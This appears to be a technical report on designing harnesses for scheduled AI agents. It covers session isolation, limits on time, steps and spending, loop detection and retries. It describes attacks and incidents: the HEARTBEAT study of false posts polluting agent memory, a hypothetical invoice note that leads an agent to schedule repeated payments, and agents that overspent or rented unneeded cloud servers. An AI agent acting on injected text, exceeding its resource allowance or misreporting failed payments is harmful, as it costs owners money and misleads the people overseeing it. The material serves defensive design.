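Shapira and colleagues were studying security and don't report how many starts were due or how many failed. They also used an early version of OpenClaw, and an upgrade on February 10, during the study, fixed part of the problem. Their account therefore can't be used to estimate how often OpenClaw misses a start today. But it does show how easily the presence of a person can mask an unreliable scheduler, and nobody is present for the invoice job at 02:00.

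### What the new session contains

Once a run does start, the harness has to decide what the model will see besides the saved prompt. Products differ widely.

| What the run inherits | Example | What the invoice agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's whole conversation | OpenClaw's heartbeat, by default | Last night's payments and whatever the clerk has discussed since |
| The job's own earlier runs | A named session in OpenClaw | Every previous night's work, or a summary of it |
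| Memory files, but no conversation | A cron job in Nous Research's Hermes | Notes that earlier sessions saved |
| A new session and fresh copies of the chosen repositories | Anthropic's cloud tasks, normally | The prompt and any rules stored in the repository |

A new session may still contain material from earlier ones. Hermes, for example, starts every cron job without the previous conversation but loads its two memory files. If an earlier session wrote a false statement into one of them, the new run reads it as part of its own notes.

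### The HEARTBEAT study

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how false information travels along this route. An OpenClaw heartbeat reaches the model as another user message in the owner's conversation. The agent may then read email, news or a social network, and the results stay in the conversation history. The chat window hides the heartbeat's prompt and tool calls, and if the agent finds nothing urgent, the owner sees nothing. When the owner later asks a question, the hidden results are still in the model's context as it answers.

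To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The five OpenClaw agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had personalities ranging from bold to sceptical. Nine false posts recommended software versions with known security holes, unsafe investment services (all fictional) or academic papers that don't exist. The posts contained no instructions to the agents, so they were misinformation rather than prompt injection. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it later recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

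In the first experiment, a heartbeat read one false post and the user immediately asked a related question in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the bold agent was misled 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. The average for the five agents was 47%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and anyone can fake agreement by opening several accounts. Allowing the agents to search the web lowered the average only to 44%. The agents didn't always search, and there was no real record of the investment services to find.

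The second experiment tested whether the false claim would outlast the conversation. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks and the user asked it to save what it had learned, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to update its memory file. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the question there. The third experiment repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed, and with OpenClaw trimming old tool results from the model's input. The table gives the results without web search.

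| User's request to save | One post: claim saved | One post: misled later | One in 20: claim saved | One in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

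With web search, the highest rate of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2% in the second experiment and from 17.8% to 11.1% in the third.

The 91% and 76% come from conditions that favoured the attacker, in which the heartbeat went straight to the false post and the user asked for everything useful to be saved. The third experiment is closer to ordinary use, and its rates are much lower but also less certain. The percentages are consistent with one run of each of the 45 combinations of nine scenarios and five agents, so a few different outcomes could noticeably change a row. That may be why the direct instruction scored below the polite request. All the agents used one small model and the OpenClaw version of January 24, so the rates may not hold for other models or newer versions.

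The first row is the most relevant to separate sessions. Without a request to save, no false claim reached the memory file, and none affected a later session. If heartbeats had their own session, the false post wouldn't be in the conversation when the owner asked a question or said "save what you've learned today". That would block the route that all three experiments measured. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate sessions as one remedy, but they didn't test any.

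Separation would still leave other routes open. An agent in its own session can write to a memory file that later sessions load. OpenClaw's *Configuration* also describes a step that saves lasting notes before the harness shortens a long conversation, but the experiments give no separate rate for that step. OpenClaw's isolated cron jobs have also, by default, posted a brief summary to the main conversation. That summary could include a false claim, though the owner would have a chance to see it.

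OpenClaw added an option for separate heartbeat sessions on March 14, 2026. According to the change note, reproduced in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026), the option lowers costs by leaving out the full conversation, which cuts a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and vendors bill for) to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, daily use falls from about 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000. The option is still off by default.

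### What a fresh session loses

A fresh session contains no record of earlier decisions. Suppose the manager rejects the $7,200 invoice at 09:00 because the supplier has billed the same work twice. The next night's agent finds the invoice still unpaid and proposes paying it again. OpenClaw offers named sessions for jobs designed to depend on earlier work, such as a daily report that builds on the previous one.

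The conversation from an earlier run is a poor record of what happened. It might contain the agent's message "filed ten payments" even though two of them failed, and it won't contain a manager's decision made in the accounting system. An agent that reads the conversation may also repeat old tasks. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt includes the sensible instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", but the model may not follow it.

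For the invoice job, the decision belongs in the accounting system, where the invoice can be marked "rejected". Hermes can run a script before the agent starts and add its output to the prompt, so a fixed script could list the payments refused last night. Knowledge that fits no database field, such as one supplier's habit of billing in two halves, can go into a notes file that the agent may read but not change. The run then gets the information it needs from earlier runs without carrying over last night's text from strangers.

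A shared session is more useful while a person is working with the agent. The owner is then more likely to notice when the agent relies on something odd. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends a shared session for monitoring something "in this thread while we work" and a fresh session for each cron job.

Isolation can also separate items within one night's work. OpenClaw can start one isolated run for each new Gmail message. If the invoice job worked this way, an invoice containing malicious instructions couldn't influence how the agent handled the other nine. But the runs would need a shared record to enforce the limit of ten payments.

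### When the agent can write the schedule

Some agents can create their own scheduled jobs. Docker's tool lets the agent register an instruction and a time, and the harness returns the instruction to the same session at that time. OpenClaw and Hermes also give the agent tools to add and change jobs. This is convenient when an owner says "remind me on Friday", but it also lets the agent schedule a bad instruction to run repeatedly.

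Suppose an invoice contains a hidden note telling the agent to check every Monday for an outstanding balance and pay it. If the agent saves the note as a scheduled job, it makes a bad payment every week instead of just once, even after somebody deletes the invoice. The note also gains authority, because the agent first read it in a stranger's document but now receives it as the job's own prompt. Anthropic's cloud tasks treat a saved prompt as the assignment because an authorized session on the owner's account stored it, but that doesn't establish who wrote the prompt. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which hostile text leads to an action, persists in the agent's stored state and then spreads through automation. The review doesn't measure how often these attacks succeed.

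Agents seem to make little use of schedules unprompted. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to schedule steps towards their goals through heartbeats and cron jobs, but the agents rarely did, even after the upgrade. This is weak reassurance, because a hidden note would contain exact instructions for what to schedule.

The simplest restriction is to keep scheduling tools away from scheduled runs, as PraisonAI does by default. Hermes also disables them inside every cron job, and Anthropic's command for creating cloud tasks doesn't work inside a cloud session. However, Hermes's rule doesn't cover ordinary conversations, where the agent may read a hostile web page, so new jobs created there should wait for the owner's approval.

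Other restrictions limit the damage from a bad job. Docker's schedules disappear when the session restarts. Tasks that Claude creates inside a Claude Code session expire after seven days, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*. OpenClaw can record which connected tools a job was allowed to use when it was created and limit the job to those tools, checking the list against current policy at every run. The job then can't use a payment service that its owner connects later, but it can still misuse the tools it started with.

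Text that arrives with the trigger needs similar care. A program that starts one of Anthropic's cloud tasks by web request can attach a message, such as the text of an alert, and so can anyone who obtains the task's access token. Anthropic therefore wraps the message in a block that marks it as untrusted and tells the model to ignore instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. A prompt that needs the message should refer to it narrowly. For example, "investigate the alert in this block" is much safer than "do what this block says". The label is only text, so the model can still follow instructions in the message when it shouldn't.

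OpenClaw's mail trigger adds a restriction outside the model. A new email can start an agent only if the sender is on a list and passes authentication, and that agent can't send or change mail. For the invoice job, such an agent could read each invoice and pass its number and amount to fixed code. The agent would have no access to the payment tool.

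## Limits on running time, steps and spending

By default, the invoice run ends when the model writes a closing message, but the model is not guaranteed to write one. Whether it does depends on the history it receives, which may be mostly error messages when a run goes badly.

The harness enforces a hard limit by counting something that only goes up, such as minutes, answers or dollars, and ending the run when the count reaches a number the owner chose. An instruction to "stop after 50 steps" is no substitute, because the model can miscount or lose the instruction when earlier context is summarized.

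*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in one of NVIDIA's public code repositories. Its loop ends when the model returns a tool call or some usable text. If the model returns nothing, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. If something in the history caused the empty answer, it is still there on the next attempt.

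### Endless loops in published code

Hou and colleagues call this failure an *infinite agentic loop*. They define it as a path through the program that keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that make the agent's stored state grow, without an effective limit. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, so a loop with only that kind of exit still qualifies.

Common frameworks for building agents offer limits. OpenAI's raises an error after a maximum number of turns, and LangChain's has a cap that may allow an infinite loop if switched off, according to its documentation. But developers can leave a limit out or attach it to the wrong part of the program. Suppose a second model checks the invoice agent's summary and sends the agent back to work whenever it finds a mistake. A cap of 50 turns on the agent limits each attempt, but the checker can still send it back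 any number of times.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, an analyser that looks for such gaps without running the program. It first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories, exits and limits in a project's Python code. Some loops don't appear in that code because the developer only registers the tools and the framework runs the loop, so IAL-Scan also contains descriptions of how eight frameworks behave. It then combines everything into a graph and finds the groups of steps that can lead back to themselves.

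For each group that makes costly calls or enlarges the history, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether the program loops again, which could be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path. The language model GPT-5.5 screens out likely false alarms, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

The analyser searched 6,549 repositories and found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. Screening left 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six loops did have limits, but these were hard to find in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

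| What repeats without an effective limit | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation to another agent, or feedback from an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

One of the retry failures is in a program called LiteRAG, which prompts a model for a plan until it gets one it can parse. It ignores parsing errors and retries with no limit on attempts or time.

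Hou and colleagues also recorded the causes of each failure, and one failure can have several. All 68 lack an effective limit by definition. In 28, a tool controls the retry, in 26 the model decides when to stop, and in 23 an exit is missing. In 19, the history or other state grows on each pass, so every repetition costs more than the last. The researchers confirmed by reading the code that these failures are possible, so the counts don't show how often they have actually happened.

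The analyser can't detect a loop that has a limit but makes no progress. An invoice agent with a cap of 50 steps could look up the same missing order 45 times and then stop. Hou and colleagues exclude this kind of failure because it can't be inferred from code alone. The analyser can also wrongly flag a loop that looks endless in the repository if a server's time limit would stop it.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The collection contains only public Python projects that use one of the eight frameworks and have at least one GitHub star, and many may never have run unattended. The analyser also misses cases. Hou and colleagues found seven by checking the extra alerts from two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. They didn't search the other 6,285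 for missed cases. The screening also varies between runs, and two repeats recovered 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

The owner of a job can ask a coding agent to look for these loops but needs to check the result. Codex, given three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68 failures among 140 alerts. It hit a timeout or an error in 75 of the 264 projects.

### What each limit misses

The invoice run needs several limits because each one misses different problems. The settings below suit a run that normally takes about six minutes and needs at most 33 answers and 32 tool calls.

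| Limit | Setting for the invoice job | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on each call | 60 seconds | A long series of quick calls |
| Time limit on the run | 30 minutes | Fast spending within the 30 minutes |
| Step cap | 50 answers and 50 tool calls | The size and price of each step |
| Token cap | 3 million input tokens | Charges for anything except the model |
| Money cap | $15 per run | Costs that the harness can't see or price |
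| Cap on all runs in a day | $30 | Waste that stays below the cap |

The step cap sets separate limits on answers and tool calls because one answer can contain several calls. If the only limit were 50 answers, an agent that made ten look-ups per answer could make 500 look-ups. If the agent can start other agents, their steps have to count towards the same total, or each new agent would start with a full allowance.

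A time limit alone can stop an agent much too late. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security firm, describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were in progress.

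Churchill (2026) retells the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with read and write access to its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record, with no attacker involved.

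The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at about $3.33 each. A one-hour time limit wouldn't have stopped it before the bill reached $50,000. If the calls were evenly spaced, a 30-minute limit would still have allowed about 7,500 calls, costing $25,000. A cap of 50 calls would have ended the run within about 12 seconds, at a cost of less than $170.

Such a high rate also suggests that the answers contained many calls or that several loops were running at once, since a single loop making one call per answer and waiting a few seconds for each would have been slower. In both cases, a cap on the number of answers in one loop would have been too weak.

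Churchill, whose company runs its own unattended agents, concludes that the harness should check the limit before each paid action. A dashboard or a spending alert comes too late for a loop this fast. This is sound advice for controlling spending, but it wouldn't have protected the company's data. An agent with write access to a billing database can do serious damage in its first few calls, so the narrow permissions described earlier are still necessary.

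### How the limits fit together

The timeout on a single call should be well below the time limit on the run. If both were 30 minutes, one order look-up that never returned would use up the whole run, and the agent would not reach the remaining invoices. With a timeout of 60 seconds, the agent loses a minute and can go on to the next invoice. Calls to the model need a timeout too, because the harness can otherwise wait forever for an answer.

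AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows*, a page of design advice for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends timeouts on both individual functions and the whole workflow. A function needs a timeout on its own server too, because it may keep running there after the harness stops waiting for it. AWS also suggests closing sessions that wait too long for a person's input, which would end a run that stalls overnight on a permission request.

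A timeout can also be too short. AWS advises allowing for *cold starts*, the delay when a service has to start up before it can respond, and rounding up. This matters for a nightly job because the accounting system may have been idle for hours. A look-up that times out too early only loses the agent a little time, but if a payment request times out, it is unclear whether the payment went through.

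The run's time limit is still useful alongside the 60-second timeout and the cap of 50 calls. If every call took just under a minute, 50 calls would take almost 50 minutes, plus the time the model needed to answer. The time limit would end a run like this, in which everything was slow but nothing had failed.

The harness should refuse to start a call that might not finish before the run's time limit. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes and a payment call can take up to 60 seconds. If the agent requests a payment at 29 minutes and 30 seconds, the limit could cut the call off halfway. If the harness accepts no payment requests after 29 minutes, every call has time to succeed or time out before the run ends.

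A run's time limit plus the few minutes it needs to shut down should be less than the interval between runs. An hourly job could have a 50-minute limit and five minutes to shut down. If its runs regularly took 65 minutes and the scheduler skipped any start that came due during a run, the job would run only every two hours. A nightly job has plenty of time before its next run, but it should finish before the finance team arrives at 09:00.

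Cloud platforms and build pipelines often have their own time limits, which should be longer than the harness's limit plus the shutdown time. If the run is allowed 30 minutes and shutdown takes five, a platform limit of 40 minutes leaves five minutes to spare. With a limit of 25 minutes, the platform would kill the harness before it could end the run properly.

### How token use grows

Each time the harness calls the model, it sends the whole history again. If the first request contains *c* tokens and every step adds *g*, the second request contains *c* + *g* tokens, the third *c* + 2*g*, and the last of *n* requests *c* + (*n* − 1)*g*. The total input is therefore

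*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table uses a first request of 10,000 tokens, growth of 2,000 tokens per step and a hypothetical price of $3 per million input tokens.

| Steps | Tokens in the last request | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 74,000 | 1.39 million | $4.16 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million | $8.85 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | $32.70 |
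| 200 | 408,000 | 41.8 million | $125.40 |

Raising the step cap from 50 to 200 multiplies the maximum input, and therefore the largest possible bill, by about 14, unless a token or money cap stops the run first.

The invoice job's cap of 3 million tokens corresponds to about 50 steps. The harness can enforce the cap before sending a request because it can measure the length of the history. After 50 steps the run has used 2.95 million tokens, and the next request would add 110,000, so the harness doesn't send it. The model's output also costs money, usually more per token than its input, but the invoice agent writes only short requests and one email. The money cap of $15 allows for this output.

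The total also depends on how the agent groups its calls. If it finishes the invoice job in six answers instead of 33, and each call still adds 2,000 tokens, the input comes to 252,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the earlier total.

Real steps also vary in size, and large results add the most input when they come early. Suppose the fifth step in a run of 33 fetches an invoice with a long attachment, which adds 50,000 tokens to the history. The harness sends those tokens in each of the next 28 requests, and the resulting 1.4 million tokens double the run's input. The harness can prevent this by cutting long tool results to a fixed length, as long as the agent can still fetch the part it needs.

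Very long runs usually cost less than the formula predicts. Many vendors charge less for text they have recently processed, and most harnesses summarise the history before it becomes too long for the model. In the example above, the history reaches 200,000 tokens at step 96. If the harness kept it at that length afterwards, 200 steps would use about 31 million tokens instead of 41.8 million. That is still more than ten times the total for 50 steps.

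SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example with steeper growth from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. In it, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. To grow that fast at a constant price per token, each turn would have to add about five times the length of the first request. That is possible if the first question is very short and the tools return long documents, but it would be unusual for a job like the invoice run, which starts with a long prompt.

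OWASP's example also shows why a limit on each request isn't enough. No single turn costs more than 50 cents, but if the cost per turn rises evenly, 100 turns cost about $25. Ten such sessions in a day would cost about $250, and only a cap on their combined cost would prevent that.

### Choosing a time limit from past runs

The 30-minute limit should be based on how long earlier runs took. Suppose the finance team has timed 60 runs and checked that each completed its task. Half finished within 6 minutes, 57 finished within 11, and the slowest took 14.

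A limit of 11 minutes would cut off about one good run in 20, or 18 a year. Each of these might leave six suppliers paid and four unpaid, for a clerk to sort out in the morning. A limit of 14 minutes, the longest time so far, would still cut off about six good runs a year. If future nights resemble past ones, each run has a 1 in 61 chance of taking longer than that.

With a limit of 30 minutes, roughly twice the longest run, cut-offs should be rare, though 60 runs are too few to show how rare. A stuck run would continue for 16 minutes longer than under the 14-minute limit. If four runs a year got stuck, that would add about an hour of waiting, all of it at night, but a clerk would avoid up to six mornings of repairs. The step and money caps limit what a stuck run can spend in the extra time, so the longer limit is better for the invoice job. A job that locks a database other people need might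 require a shorter limit.

If the team recalculates the limit every month using only completed runs, the runs that the old limit cut off drop out of the data. The remaining runs are shorter on average, so the new limit is shorter too and cuts off even more good runs the following month. To prevent this, the records should include each cut-off run as having lasted at least as long as the limit. The team should also time some new runs after switching to another model, which may be slower or group its calls differently.

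### Detecting repeated calls

A hard limit stops a stuck run only after the run has used its whole allowance. The harness can often end such a run sooner by checking whether the agent keeps making the same call.

To do this, it makes a *fingerprint* of each tool call by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed order and running them through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same short code. It then compares the code with those of, say, the last 20 calls. If the agent looks up order 4417 three times, the same code appears three times, even if the agent did something else in between.

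When a model repeats the same call, the harness can first warn it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness inserts reminders when the model has to make a decision. The reminders are meant to counteract models' tendency to lose sight of their original instructions in long sessions. A reminder that the agent has already looked up the same order three times might be enough to make it move on to the next invoice. But the model can ignore a reminder, so the harness should end the run if the model keeps making the call.

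An agent may have a legitimate reason to repeat a call, such as checking whether the accounting system has finished processing a payment. The harness can allow for this by including the result in the fingerprint, so that only the same call with the same result counts as a repeat. If every result contains the current time, no two fingerprints will match, so the harness has to leave such fields out.

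Small variations in the arguments also defeat the check. The agent might look for order "4417", then "PO-4417", then "PO 4417", and then search by the supplier's name. These calls have four different fingerprints, although the agent is looking for the same order each time. Removing spaces and prefixes would make the first three match, but not the fourth.

The security company Forcepoint simulated a loop in which the agent's calls differ from one another. A research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with an endless supply of "related topics", and it followed them one after another. Without limits, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and an automatic stop for sudden growth in the number of tasks, it made one call for $0.02.

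The gap between $10 and $0.02 is a poor guide to real savings. Forcepoint chose both the price per call and the ceiling of 500 calls for the demonstration, and it hadn't seen this attack in a real system. An agent that stops after one call may also fail at legitimate research. But the example does show why fingerprints can't replace a cap, since each call was about a new topic and there was no repetition to detect.

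For a job with a known task, the harness can measure progress directly. In the invoice run, a useful call reads a new invoice, finds a new order or files a new payment. If ten calls in a row do none of these, the agent is probably stuck, even if the calls all differ. This rule would count all four searches for order 4417 toward the ten. It could also stop an agent that was solving a difficult case, though a person should probably review difficult payment cases anyway.

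### Costs outside the model

Token caps only limit the cost of running the model. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a case in which most of the money went to other costs. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. On May 9, 2026, an AI agent with the username JertLinc3522 opened an issue on DN42's code-hosting site. The agent was trying to join the network and scan it, and its operator was billed $6,531.30 by Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

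*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the deployment hit errors, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created more servers and load balancers (machines that distribute traffic), which accounted for most of the bill. The operator noticed after about a day, and AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so the details of what the operator did and intended are less certain than the amount of the original bill.

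The charges averaged about $272 an hour over the day. A token cap could have stopped the agent from renting more servers, but it would not have affected those already running, which cost money whether or not the agent is active. A time limit on the run would not have stopped those charges either. If the agent had rented the servers in its first five minutes and the harness had ended the run after 30, AWS would have kept charging for them until somebody switched them off.

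If the agent's requests to deploy the template were identical, the third would have triggered the fingerprint check, but two sets of servers could already have been running by then.

To limit such costs, the harness has to calculate them before it carries out the request. It could count a server at $2 an hour as $48, the price of a full day, and subtract that from the run's budget at once. Under the invoice job's $15 cap, it would refuse the request. It could also give every server an expiry time, so that the server shuts down even if nobody remembers it. The simplest protection is a credential that can't rent servers, like the one the invoice job has.

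A spending cap can't rely on the cloud provider's bill. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn billing data lags about a day behind an agent's spending. The accounting agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour, and the DN42 agent ran up its whole bill in a day. The harness therefore needs to keep its own running total from a price list, which the finance team can later compare with the bill.

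The daily cap needs a total that all runs share. Without one, a job mistakenly scheduled for every minute could run 1,440 times a day. At 50 cents each, every run would be far below its own cap, but together they would cost $720. The invoice job's daily cap of $30 allows one normal run and one repeat. Each run should reserve its $15 before it starts and return what it doesn't use. Otherwise, two runs that start together could both spend the same remaining $15.

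If several jobs share one daily cap, a runaway job can use up the money that the others need. An invoice run could then fail because a report on web traffic got stuck. Each job should therefore have its own daily cap, in addition to a larger one for the whole account.

The account's spending cap also has to be enforced outside the harness, because the harness can't count calls that don't pass through it. Wiggers reports that attackers extracted access keys from a three-person agency and used them to run Claude through AWS, which left the agency with a $14,000 bill in one day. To guard against a stolen key, the invoice job needs a limit at the provider that blocks further use of the key, since nobody would read an alert sent at 02:00 until morning.

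## How often to retry a failed step or run

Some failures disappear if the harness waits a few seconds and tries again. If the accounting system is restarting when the agent looks up order 4417, a second lookup will probably succeed. Other failures recur no matter how often the harness retries, and each retry uses some of the run's time and money. The harness therefore needs rules for which failures to retry, how long to wait and when to give up.

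### Sorting failures

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by what the agent should do next. After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a bad value, the agent should correct the value and call again. If permission is denied, the agent should stop and tell the user. The table applies this to the invoice run.

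| What may cure the failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The accounting system is restarting (HTTP error 503) or has received too many requests (429) | The harness waits and sends the same request again |
| A changed request | The agent left a digit out of an order number | The harness shows the model the error and allows two corrected calls |
| Neither | Somebody has revoked the job's token, or the token lacks a permission (403) | The harness stops trying and leaves the work for a person |

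If a call fails because a server is restarting, the harness can retry it without involving the model. Showing the model the error requires another request with the whole history, and the model may not react sensibly. Woo and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a transient error appeared in the tool's result, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Larger commercial models may do better, but a few lines of code can retry a look-up every time.

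The model has to correct a malformed request before it is retried. AWS's client libraries, the code through which programs call its services, never retry after a validation error, because the same request would fail again. An agent that gets the error "no order 441" can look for a digit missing from the order number.

Clear instructions help a model decide what to do after a failed call. Woo and colleagues added a note after each failure that described the error and instructed the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the note raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark of 24 tasks, some of which involved silently corrupted data. Their software inferred the kind of error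 from its wording, and results improved further when the agent's own software supplied the exact kind. The invoice harness should therefore pass on the accounting system's error codes instead of a vague "request failed".

If retrying can't help, the response depends on how much of the job is affected. A revoked token blocks every remaining call, so the harness should end the run. If the accounting system denies access to one order, the agent can skip that invoice and continue with the others.

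Some errors are hard to sort. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* notes that new data can take time to spread between servers, so a request that fails now may succeed a moment later. An order that a clerk entered at 01:59 might be missing at 02:00 and present a minute later, so one delayed retry after "not found" is reasonable. A timed-out payment request fits no row of the table, because the payment may have gone through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency key makes it safe or there is proof that the first request had no effect.

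### How retries multiply

Several programs may retry the same request independently, which multiplies the number of attempts. Suppose the scheduler, the harness and the network client each allow three retries. The scheduler can launch the run four times, the harness can make the call four times in each run, and the client can send the request four times for each call. A single order look-up can then reach the accounting system 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the same figure for a database behind a web page and two servers, all three of which retry. AWS describes a five-layer stack in which three tries at each layer multiply the load on a failing database by 243.

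The invoice job's timeout is 60 seconds per attempt, so 64 attempts could take more than an hour, even without pauses between them. The model can add another layer of retries, which is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in any configuration file. If the model retries each failed order look-up three times, the maximum rises to 256 attempts.

AWS generally recommends retrying at a single point in the stack. For the invoice job, that point should be the harness, which has access to the error and to the run's remaining time and money. The owner then has to turn off retries in the network client, where they are often on by default. AWS's libraries, for example, make up to three attempts per request unless the developer changes the setting.

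Retrying in only one place still doesn't limit the total number of retries. If the accounting system is down and the harness makes four attempts at each of ten order look-ups, it sends 40 requests that have little chance of success. A shared *retry budget* caps the total by giving all calls one allowance of retries. Google suggests a budget for each server process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which the process stops retrying failed requests.

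The invoice job could have a budget of ten retries a night, with at most three for any one call. If the model repeats a failed call, the harness can detect the repeat by its fingerprint and count it against the same budget.

If the first run failed because of a problem that may clear up with time, the scheduler could launch the job once more, at 03:00. The second run could use only what remained of the night's ten retries. An order look-up would then reach the accounting system at most eight times instead of 64. One relaunch also fits within the job's daily spending cap.

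### Backoff and jitter

Retrying immediately can make an overload worse. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. If clients retry those 100 a second later, when another 10,100 new requests arrive, the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. A second after that it rejects 300, and the overload keeps growing even though new requests arrive at the same rate.

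*Exponential backoff* reduces this pressure by doubling the wait after every failure. For example, the harness might wait 2, 4 and then 8 seconds before its three retries. Programs that allow more retries usually set a maximum wait, such as 30 seconds. If the service's reply includes a wait time, the harness should use that instead. If that wait is longer than the time left in the run, the harness should give up immediately.

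Backoff alone doesn't help much when many clients fail at the same moment, because they all wait the same length of time and retry together. *Jitter* randomizes each wait, and a wider random range spreads the retries out more. If 100 clients each wait 8 seconds plus a random fraction of a second, all 100 retry within one second. If each instead waits a random time between 0 and 8 seconds, about 12 retry each second.

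Even a single invoice job shares its services with other companies' jobs. AWS has found that daily jobs often arrive within the first few seconds after midnight, and it considers adding jitter to all periodic work. Each machine keeps its own offset from run to run, so engineers can recognise the pattern of a recurring overload. The invoice job could therefore always start at 02:07 instead of 02:00.

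### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* temporarily stops all requests to a service that keeps failing. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a program that sits between several agents and their model provider. At first the breaker is "closed" and requests pass through. Once it has counted at least 20 requests and half or more have failed, it "opens" and immediately rejects every new request. After 10 seconds it becomes "half-open" and lets a single request through as a test. The breaker closes if that request succeeds and opens again if it fails.

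A threshold of 20 requests is too high for the invoice run, which makes only 32 tool calls, because most of the run would be over by the time the breaker opened. It would be better to stop calling the accounting system once look-ups for three invoices in a row have failed, either because they used up their retries or because the budget was empty.

AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they switch a system between two modes, which is difficult to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to limit retries with a *token bucket*. Each retry uses a token, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate, so when the bucket is empty, retries can continue only at that rate. First attempts are always sent, so clients can use a service again as soon as it recovers.

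The argument against blocking first attempts is good for a busy web service but weaker for scheduled agent runs. An agent's first attempt is a whole run, which can cost several dollars and leave some invoices paid and others unpaid. If the previous three runs have failed, the owner probably wants to block the next one.

Solace and OpenClaw both limit consecutive failures, which acts as a circuit breaker for the schedule. The threshold should depend on the kind of failure. A revoked token justifies suspending the schedule after one failure, but a brief outage doesn't.

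A suspended schedule can also have a half-open state, in which fixed code tests the token each night and resumes the schedule when the test succeeds. But if three runs have failed for unknown reasons, a successful test is poor evidence that the fourth will work, so a person should decide whether to resume.

### Many agents retrying at once

On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents at once with one API key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. To study the problem, they built HiveMind, which limits simultaneous requests, tracks the provider's rate limits, slows down after errors and retries failed requests without showing the agents the errors.

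HiveMind was tested on a simulated model API with adjustable rate limits and error rates. Simulated agents made a series of calls and failed at the first error they couldn't recover from. With five agents and no random errors, none failed. In the six scenarios with ten or more agents, between 73% and 100% failed without HiveMind and between 0% and 18% failed with it.

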